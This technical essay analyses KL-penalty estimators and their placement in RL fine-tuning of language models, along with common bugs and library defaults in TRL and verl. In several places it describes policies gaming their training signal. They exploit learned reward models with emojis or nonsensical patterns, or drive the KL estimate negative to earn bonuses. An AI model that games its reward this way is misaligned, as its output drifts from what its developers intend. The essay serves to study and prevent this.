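Tang and Munos's suggested explanation, low KL, does not reconcile the results by itself. A β of 0.05 is 50 times their 0.001 and should keep the policy closer to the reference, where the forward and reverse KL are even more alike. The gap in *A Comedy of Estimators* therefore probably comes from something else, such as the future terms or different restraint on the policy.

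The future terms can be large in a long response. If each token contributes 0.001 nats and 500 tokens follow, switching from k3 to k2 in loss corrects an average error of 0.001 in the weight on a token's score. Switching to k1 in reward makes the same correction and also adds future terms that total 0.5. Much of the 0.5 is the same whichever token the policy picks, so it cancels on average, but the remainder can be much larger than 0.001.

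This may be why k2 and k3 in loss gave such similar benchmark scores, while k1 in reward scored higher than k3 in loss. Tang and Munos introduce their whole-response estimators only for the distillation runs, so their reward experiment probably also compared token-level gradients. However, the future terms do not explain the higher score, because they make the gradient follow the stated objective more closely, and that objective includes staying near the reference as well as answering correctly.

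Sampling at evaluation may also have favoured k1 in reward. The policy trained with k1 in reward had lower entropy than the one trained with k3 in loss, and a policy with lower entropy produces its most likely answer more often when answers are sampled. The tests sampled at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. *A Comedy of Estimators* concludes that neither the entropy nor the forward KL directly explains the difference in scores. Repeating the tests at a lower temperature would show how much of the lead depends on random sampling.

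### Samples from many updates ago

*A Comedy of Estimators* also tests extremely asynchronous training, in which the generating copy can lag ten updates behind. Qwen2.5-7B trained on MATH, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 trained on Countdown, a puzzle of combining given numbers to reach a target. Both used Dr. GRPO with 16 responses per prompt, up to 4,096 tokens per response and β = 0.005, for at most 350 steps.

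Training was unstable without a penalty, with k1 in the loss, and with k3 in the reward. It stayed stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss. After the MATH runs, k1 in the reward again scored higher than k3 in the loss on every test.

None of the four choices gives the exact gradient of the sequence KL on samples this old, as the paper acknowledges, so an exact gradient can't explain why two of them worked. Those two, k1 in reward and k3 in loss, may have worked because they still pull the policy towards the reference, which k1 in loss and k3 in reward do not do reliably. A pull in roughly the right direction may be enough to prevent instability.

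These runs are also the strongest evidence for using a penalty at all when a program checks the answers. In the on-policy experiments, weaker penalties gave better scores, but here a β of only 0.005 stabilised training that was otherwise unstable. Because the experiment used only one β, it cannot show whether the ranking of k1 in reward and k3 in loss depends on the strength of the penalty. A penalty may also hold back progress while it stabilises training. The paper cites earlier work in which regularly resetting the reference closed the performance gap between runs with and without a KL penalty.

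### Whole-response estimates in a diffusion model

*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (Ou, Han and colleagues, December 2025) compared k1, k2 and k3 as loss terms for a diffusion language model. Such a model starts from a fully masked response and fills in the tokens over many steps. It has no left-to-right token probabilities to compare with the reference model's, and the probability of the whole response takes too much computation to calculate. Ou and colleagues replace the logarithm of that probability with a lower bound, which they estimate by masking the response at random and measuring how well the model restores it. They then treat the whole response as a single action.

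On the Sudoku task, the reward with k2 rose steadily and ended highest. With k3, the reward stayed low throughout, and both the KL estimate and the gradient size had occasional extreme spikes. With k1, the policy made some progress at first, then its reward fluctuated violently and fell to zero about halfway through training.

k2 and k3 differ much more here than in the token-level experiments because they use the log-ratio of the entire response. If that log-ratio is −10, k2 multiplies the score by −10, while k3 multiplies it by 1 − e¹⁰, or about −22,000. In an ordinary language model, if the same 10 nats were spread evenly over 100 tokens, each token's weight would be −0.1 with k2 and −0.105 with k3. k3 also exponentiates errors in the estimated bound, which makes the problem worse. The experiment is good evidence against using k3 on whole responses, but it provides little evidence about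 GRPO's token-level version.

It is also unclear which formula the k3 run used. The paper's main text gives the usual one, but an appendix has π/ref in place of ref/π in the first term. The appendix version does not estimate the KL, and it grows very rapidly on responses that the policy has made more probable, as happens in successful training. If the code used that version, the run's failure is not evidence about k3.

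The collapse with k1 is worse than a harmless zero-mean gradient would produce. Ou and colleagues attribute it to the lack of any effective constraint, but something may also have been actively driving it, because their KL estimate fell far below zero, which a true KL cannot do. Two features of the set-up could cause this. First, they made eight updates on each batch, so k1 in the loss pushed the policy away from its own earlier samples. Second, they used a bound instead of a true log-probability. The proof that the score has a mean of zero requires probabilities that add up to 1, and the exponentiated bounds generally add up to less. The optimiser can therefore reduce k1 by loosening the bound, without bringing the policy closer to the reference.

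### Rewards that a program can check

All four teams used mathematics, Countdown or Sudoku, where answers can be checked. On such tasks the reward is close to what the designers want, so a policy that moves further from the reference to earn more reward usually gets better. A KL penalty limits that movement, so its main effect on benchmark scores is to lower them.

The KL penalty was originally meant to guard against a flawed reward model. With such a model, moving further from the reference can raise the measured reward while making the responses worse, so the estimator or placement with the highest training reward could produce the worst responses. Gao and colleagues tested a KL penalty with a learned reward model but did not compare estimators or placements. Such a comparison would need a separate measure of quality, such as their larger "gold" model.

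The small scale of the runs is another reason for caution. None of the teams trained a policy with more than about 8 billion parameters. The runs in *A Comedy of Estimators* lasted at most 350 steps, with responses of up to 4,096 tokens. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with a response limit of at least 32,768 tokens. A longer run gives the policy more time to leave the region where the forward and reverse KL agree, and a token-level loss omits more future terms when responses are longer.

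A more decisive experiment would train each choice at several values of β, repeat every run with different seeds, and plot accuracy on new questions against the sequence KL. This would show whether a choice is more accurate because its gradient is better or because its penalty is looser. Comparing token-level k2 in loss with k3 in loss and k1 in reward would show how much of any remaining difference comes from each token's own gradient and how much from the future terms.

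## Faults, defaults and recipes in training code, 2019 to 2026

The comparisons of estimators assume that the code computes the log-ratios correctly and samples from the policy it is training. Bugs can break both assumptions, whichever estimator the code uses. Some of the best-documented cases come from TRL, Hugging Face's training library, and from OpenAI's code for the experiments of Ziegler and colleagues. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) describes a reproduction of OpenAI's code whose learning curves closely matched the original's on the sentiment and description tasks.

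### When a negative KL is a warning

A single negative log-ratio is normal, and the average over a small batch can be negative too. If the policy gives two outcomes probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 and the reverse KL is 0.005, the average of 100 samples is negative about 31% of the time. The chance of ten such averages in a row all being negative is about 1 in 130,000, and an average over 10,000 samples is almost never negative.

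If the average stays negative, the tokens are not coming from the distribution whose probabilities the code is using. Write q for the distribution that actually produced them. Then

average log-ratio = E over q [log π − log ref] = KL(q, ref) − KL(q, π)

When q equals π, the last term is zero and the average cannot be negative. A negative average means that the sampled text is closer to the reference than to the policy, as the code computes them. In the extreme case of the old batch in section 1, q equalled the reference, so the average was 0 − 0.223.

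Code that logs k3 gives no such warning, but the average of r = ref/π can serve instead, as in section 3.

### Truncated sampling and suppressed end tokens

Hugging Face's *Training FAQ*, which covers PPO in TRL, attributes negative KL estimates to generation settings that prevent sampling from the policy's full distribution, such as top-k sampling with k set to 2.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
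|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Policy | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Share of samples with k = 2 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 |
| Log-ratio | −0.105 | −0.105 | 0.642 |

The reverse KL is 0.037, but every sampled token has a log-ratio of −0.105. The policy has moved probability to a token that top-2 sampling excludes, so the code computes log-ratios only on tokens that lost probability. Over 100 such tokens, the log-ratios add up to −10.5. With β = 0.1 in the reward, the penalty becomes a bonus of 1.05, which is more than the usual reward of 1 for a correct answer. The policy gets this bonus even though it generates the same text as the reference under this sampling. k3 is 0.006 per token, which looks healthy, although r is 1.11 every time.

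The other setting is a minimum length. Until the response reaches it, the generation code blocks the end-of-text token. Suppose the policy gives that token a probability of 0.99, while the reference gives it 0.1. If both models spread the remaining probability over the other tokens in the same proportions, whichever token is sampled instead has a log-ratio of log(0.01/0.9) = −4.5. Twenty such positions add up to −90, which at β = 0.1 is a bonus of 9.

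Hugging Face explains this fault with the opposite case, in which the policy gives the end token a very low probability. That can't cause negative readings, because it leaves more probability for the other tokens and so tends to make their log-ratios positive.

The FAQ also warns that driving the KL negative can be much easier for the policy than learning the task. When the code holds the penalty constant, this happens indirectly. A bonus on a token raises that token's probability, which makes its log-ratio, and so the KL estimate, less negative. But PPO also credits the bonus to earlier tokens, so the policy can learn openings that lead to more tokens with bonuses, or write longer responses to collect more of them.

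The fix is to sample from the full distribution, with no top-k or top-p limit and no minimum length. Other generation options can cause the same problem. TRL's GRPO trainer accepts a repetition penalty, a minimum token probability and a list of suppressed tokens, all of which change q without changing the π in the log-ratio. A team that wants truncated sampling can instead exclude the same tokens when computing the policy's probabilities, as DeepSeek did for V3.2.

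TRL's PPO trainer has printed a warning when the KL turned negative, with advice to check the generation settings. In a Hugging Face forum post, *Unstable PPO training*, a user quotes this warning for a KL of −5,529.82. The same run had an average importance ratio of about 2.4 × 10¹⁵, far above the limit of 10 at which the trainer skips a batch, and it ended in an error over undefined values. The user tried several remedies, including setting a minimum length, which the FAQ advises against. None of them worked, and the post doesn't establish a cause.

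### Temperature, dropout and padding

Training normally starts with the policy equal to the reference, so every log-ratio in the first batch should be zero. If any are not, the code is treating the two models differently. This check takes little compute but misses errors that affect both models equally. To catch those, the code can compare the probabilities recorded during generation with the ones it recomputes for training.

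**Temperature.** Generation code often divides the logits by a temperature, and a value below 1 makes the most likely tokens even more likely. OpenAI's 2019 code divides the logits by the same temperature when it computes log-probabilities. When Hugging Face left this step out in what it calls an informal test, the KL rose faster than expected and performance deteriorated.

The two-answer example suggests one reason. At a temperature of 0.7, a policy with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 generates A 87.9% of the time. If the code still uses the scores for 0.8 and 0.2, their average is

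0.879 × 0.2 + 0.121 × (−0.8) = 0.079

instead of zero. A constant reward now pushes the policy towards A, the next batch contains even more A, and the policy sharpens further. A good baseline removes most of this push, so the damage depends on the rest of the code.

Applying the temperature to only one of the models is a different mistake. If both models assign probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to two tokens, but the code applies the temperature only to the policy, it computes a KL of 0.022 nats per token between identical models, or 11 nats over 500 tokens.

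**Dropout.** Dropout randomly switches off part of a network's activations during training, so the model gives the same token a slightly different probability on each pass. Ziegler and colleagues turned it off for policy training, and their code does the same. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation recommends turning it off when there is a reference model, but TRL does so only if the user enables *disable_dropout*. The setting makes no difference to a model whose dropout rate is already zero.

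If two models are identical but this noise gives their log-ratio a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, k1 still averages zero, but k2 and k3 average about 0.005 because they are positive for deviations in either direction.

**Padding.** Prompts in a batch differ in length, so the code fills the short ones with padding tokens. GPT-2's output depends on each token's position, so padding must not shift the positions of the real text. For a prompt of one token followed by two padding tokens and a three-token response, OpenAI's code numbers the positions 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3. The response starts at position 1, as it would without padding. If the code counted the padding, the response would start at position 3 and its tokens' probabilities would change.

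Hugging Face's generation function already adjusts position numbers for padding. According to a comment in the reproduction's code, generation collapsed when the code also passed in position numbers. The training pass doesn't make this adjustment automatically, so the reproduction computes the positions from the mask that marks real tokens.

The choice of padding token matters too. GPT-2 has no padding token, and many users reuse the end-of-text token. The reproduction adds a separate one, as OpenAI did. Its code finds padding by comparing each token with the padding token, so if the end-of-text token were reused, the code would also treat a real end of text as padding.

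### An optimiser that moved the policy too far

The reproduction also revealed a fault outside the KL code. The optimiser, Adam, divides each parameter's step by a running measure of its gradient's size plus a small constant, ε. The deep-learning libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow apply ε at different points in the formula. Compared with TensorFlow's version, PyTorch's in effect multiplies ε by √(1 − β₂ᵗ), where t is the number of steps so far and β₂ is a decay rate unrelated to the KL coefficient. With the common value β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁵, the effective constant at the first step is about 3 × 10⁻⁷. Parameters with small gradients therefore take much larger steps early in training under PyTorch.

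Hugging Face fed the same recorded queries, responses and rewards to each version and compared the policies after two passes.

| | OpenAI's code, TensorFlow Adam | PyTorch Adam | TensorFlow's formula in PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL from the policy before the update | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
| Share of ratios clipped | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |
| Largest importance ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
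| Smallest importance ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

PyTorch's Adam moved the policy about six times as far in KL as TensorFlow's, and using TensorFlow's formula removed the difference. Results with the small GPT-2 model were similar under both optimisers. But with GPT-2 XL, the largest version, the KL from the reference spiked early in training and reached 17.5 in one run on the sentiment task, where the target was 6.

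The blog post suggests that this could also explain negative KL readings, since a large early penalty might train the policy mainly to reduce the KL. The identity above counts against this conjecture. Large steps can raise the KL, but they cannot make its average negative on samples actually drawn from the current policy, so a negative average would require a second fault.

The post's explanation of the penalty contains a sign error that a reader could copy. It defines the token KL as the policy's log-probability minus the reference's, then adds β times this value to the reward instead of subtracting it. With the post's starting β of 0.15, its last example token, which has a log-ratio of 0.635, would gain 0.095 when it should lose 0.095. Code with this error rewards the policy for moving away from the reference, and a larger β makes the drift worse.

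### Settings in current libraries

TRL's GRPO trainer puts k3 in the loss. The library verl, which *A Comedy of Estimators* used for its on-policy experiments, lets the user choose the estimator and whether the penalty goes in the reward or the loss. The table compares the defaults in Hugging Face's documentation for the development version after TRL 1.6.0 with those in verl's *Config Explanation*, last updated in October 2026.

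| | TRL, GRPO trainer | verl |
|---|---|---|
| KL term in the loss | Off (β = 0) | Off |
| Coefficient once switched on | Set by the user | 0.001 |
| Estimator in the loss | k3 | k3, with alternatives |
| Importance ratio on the KL term | Optional, off | Not among the listed estimators |
| Updates per batch of samples | 1 | 4 |
| Correction for generation software | Drops responses with a ratio above 3 | Caps token ratios at 2 |

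The last two rows affect how much a missing importance ratio matters. With TRL's defaults, each batch gets one update, so the samples are almost on-policy. verl's example configuration splits 1,024 prompts into mini-batches of 256, so the last three of the four updates use samples from a slightly older policy. If the user turns on the loss term and changes nothing else, k3 has no importance ratio to correct for this.

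TRL can add the ratio through an option called *use_bias_correction_kl*, which follows DeepSeek-V3.2.

The corrections for generation software need the probabilities recorded during generation. verl's example configuration turns off the separate switch for computing these, so users should check both that switch and the correction setting. One passage in TRL's documentation calls token-level capping the default for its correction, but the configuration defaults to dropping whole responses.

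#### Estimator names in verl

For the loss term, verl's options include *kl* (k1), *abs*, *mse* (k2) and *low_var_kl* (k3). Adding a plus sign to any of these names, as in *k3+*, gives that option k2's gradient. verl's documentation describes this gradient as unbiased, which is true only at the token level (section 6).

The name *kl* is the right choice for a penalty in the reward, but it is easy to misuse in the loss, where it selects k1, which does not restrain the policy. Writing *kl+* or *k1+* in the loss avoids the problem.

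The *abs* option, the absolute value of the log-ratio, has a gradient of its own. Its derivative is the score multiplied by 1 if the policy gives the token more probability than the reference does, and by −1 if it gives less. Averaged over the policy's samples, this is

Σ sign(π − ref) ∇π = ∇ Σ |π − ref|

so the code penalises the total absolute difference between the two distributions. In the two-answer example, the gradient is 0.32 at a policy of 0.8, compared with 0.222 for the reverse KL. At 0.55 it is 0.495, ten times the reverse KL's 0.0497. The pull does not fade as the policy approaches the reference, so a coefficient chosen for k2 or k3 would be much too strong there.

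#### Putting k1 in the reward

An appendix to *A Comedy of Estimators* lists the settings in three libraries that place the k1 estimator in the reward. The last row adds TRL, based on Hugging Face's *RLOO Trainer* documentation for version 1.9.0.

| Library | Settings |
|---|---|
| verl | *algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True*, *algorithm.kl_penalty="kl"* |
| OpenRLHF | *kl_estimator="k1"*, with *use_kl_loss* left unset |
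| SkyRL | *trainer.algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True*, *trainer.algorithm.kl_estimator_type="k1"* |
| TRL | The RLOO trainer with β above zero |

verl's current documentation still includes the reward switch. It also says that turning on the loss term means not applying KL in the reward, but elsewhere it allows for both switches being on. Someone who wants only one of the two penalties should therefore set both switches explicitly.

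TRL's RLOO trainer puts the summed log-ratio in the reward (section 2). It computes the log-ratios with the policy that generated the samples and keeps them fixed, so the penalty becomes slightly out of date if the user makes several updates per batch (section 7). The trainer also clips one importance ratio for the whole response instead of one per token. That ratio varies widely in long responses, so clipping could remove many of them from the later updates.

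Choosing between TRL's two trainers therefore also means choosing a penalty, and anyone who switches from one to the other has to choose a new β.

### Recipes that drop the penalty

TRL's default of β = 0 follows published practice. Hugging Face cites several studies, including *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, in which GRPO-style training worked without the KL term, and lists DAPO and Dr. GRPO among the methods that leave it out. TRL's settings for reproducing GSPO, a GRPO variant with one importance ratio per response, also use β = 0. The *TRL documentation* takes this value from a comment on a verl pull request, not from the GSPO paper. Prime-RL, the library used for the asynchronous runs in *A Comedy of Estimators*, seems to have removed its KL loss term.

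According to the same paper, DAPO argues against the penalty because the policy should be free to explore and change substantially, and because dropping the penalty saves memory. The exploration argument is strongest when a program checks the answers, as in the on-policy runs in section 8, where weaker penalties gave higher scores.

A reference model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, and running it on every response takes time. With β = 0, which turns off the penalty, TRL does not load the reference. verl's documentation instead recommends moving a reference model larger than 7 billion parameters out of GPU memory, which keeps the penalty but slows training.

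Turning the penalty off in TRL also stops the trainer from logging the KL, because it has no reference model to measure against. A user who wants to monitor the drift without restraining it can set β to a tiny positive value, but the trainer must then run the reference model.

### Recipes that keep it

Other recipes keep a weak penalty and update the reference during training, as DeepSeek-R1 did. ProRL, a 2025 recipe for long training runs, also combines a KL penalty with reference resets. TRL has an option, off by default, that changes the reference more gradually. When enabled, it replaces the reference every 512 steps with a mixture of 60% current policy and 40% old reference. After three updates, the starting model's share falls to 0.4³, or about 6%.

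DeepSeek-V3.2 adjusts the strength of the KL penalty by domain, using a weak penalty or none for mathematics. *A Comedy of Estimators* mentions a proposal by Vassoyan and colleagues (2025) to vary the penalty within a response, ignoring it on critical tokens so that the policy explores more there.

The asynchronous runs in section 8, which were unstable without a penalty, provide a separate reason to keep it even with a reliable reward.

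### Learned rewards

Most published reasons for dropping the penalty come from work on tasks with checkable answers and don't carry over to a reward model trained on human judgements. Hugging Face says that responses full of exclamation marks or emojis, for example, can score well with such a model, and in the worst cases so can patterns unrelated to natural language. *A Comedy of Estimators* adds that a policy exploiting a reward model can lose some of its general language ability.

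The direct evidence for the penalty is weaker than these arguments suggest, because in the experiment by Gao and colleagues the penalty acted much like early stopping. But early stopping requires someone to notice when quality begins to fall, which the learned reward does not show. A team that runs regular human evaluations could reasonably rely on early stopping, while other teams have more reason to keep the penalty and to use a form whose effect keeps growing as text becomes less likely under the reference model, such as k1 in the reward.

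For PPO with a reward model, Hugging Face's FAQ recommends keeping the KL between 0 and 10. Ziegler and colleagues set targets in the same range. These are totals for short responses. Ten nats is 0.31 per token over 32 tokens, the length limit in the FAQ's example settings, but 0.001 per token over a 10,000-token reasoning trace. A KL limit from the early papers is far stricter for a long response, so a team should choose its limit based on the expected response length.
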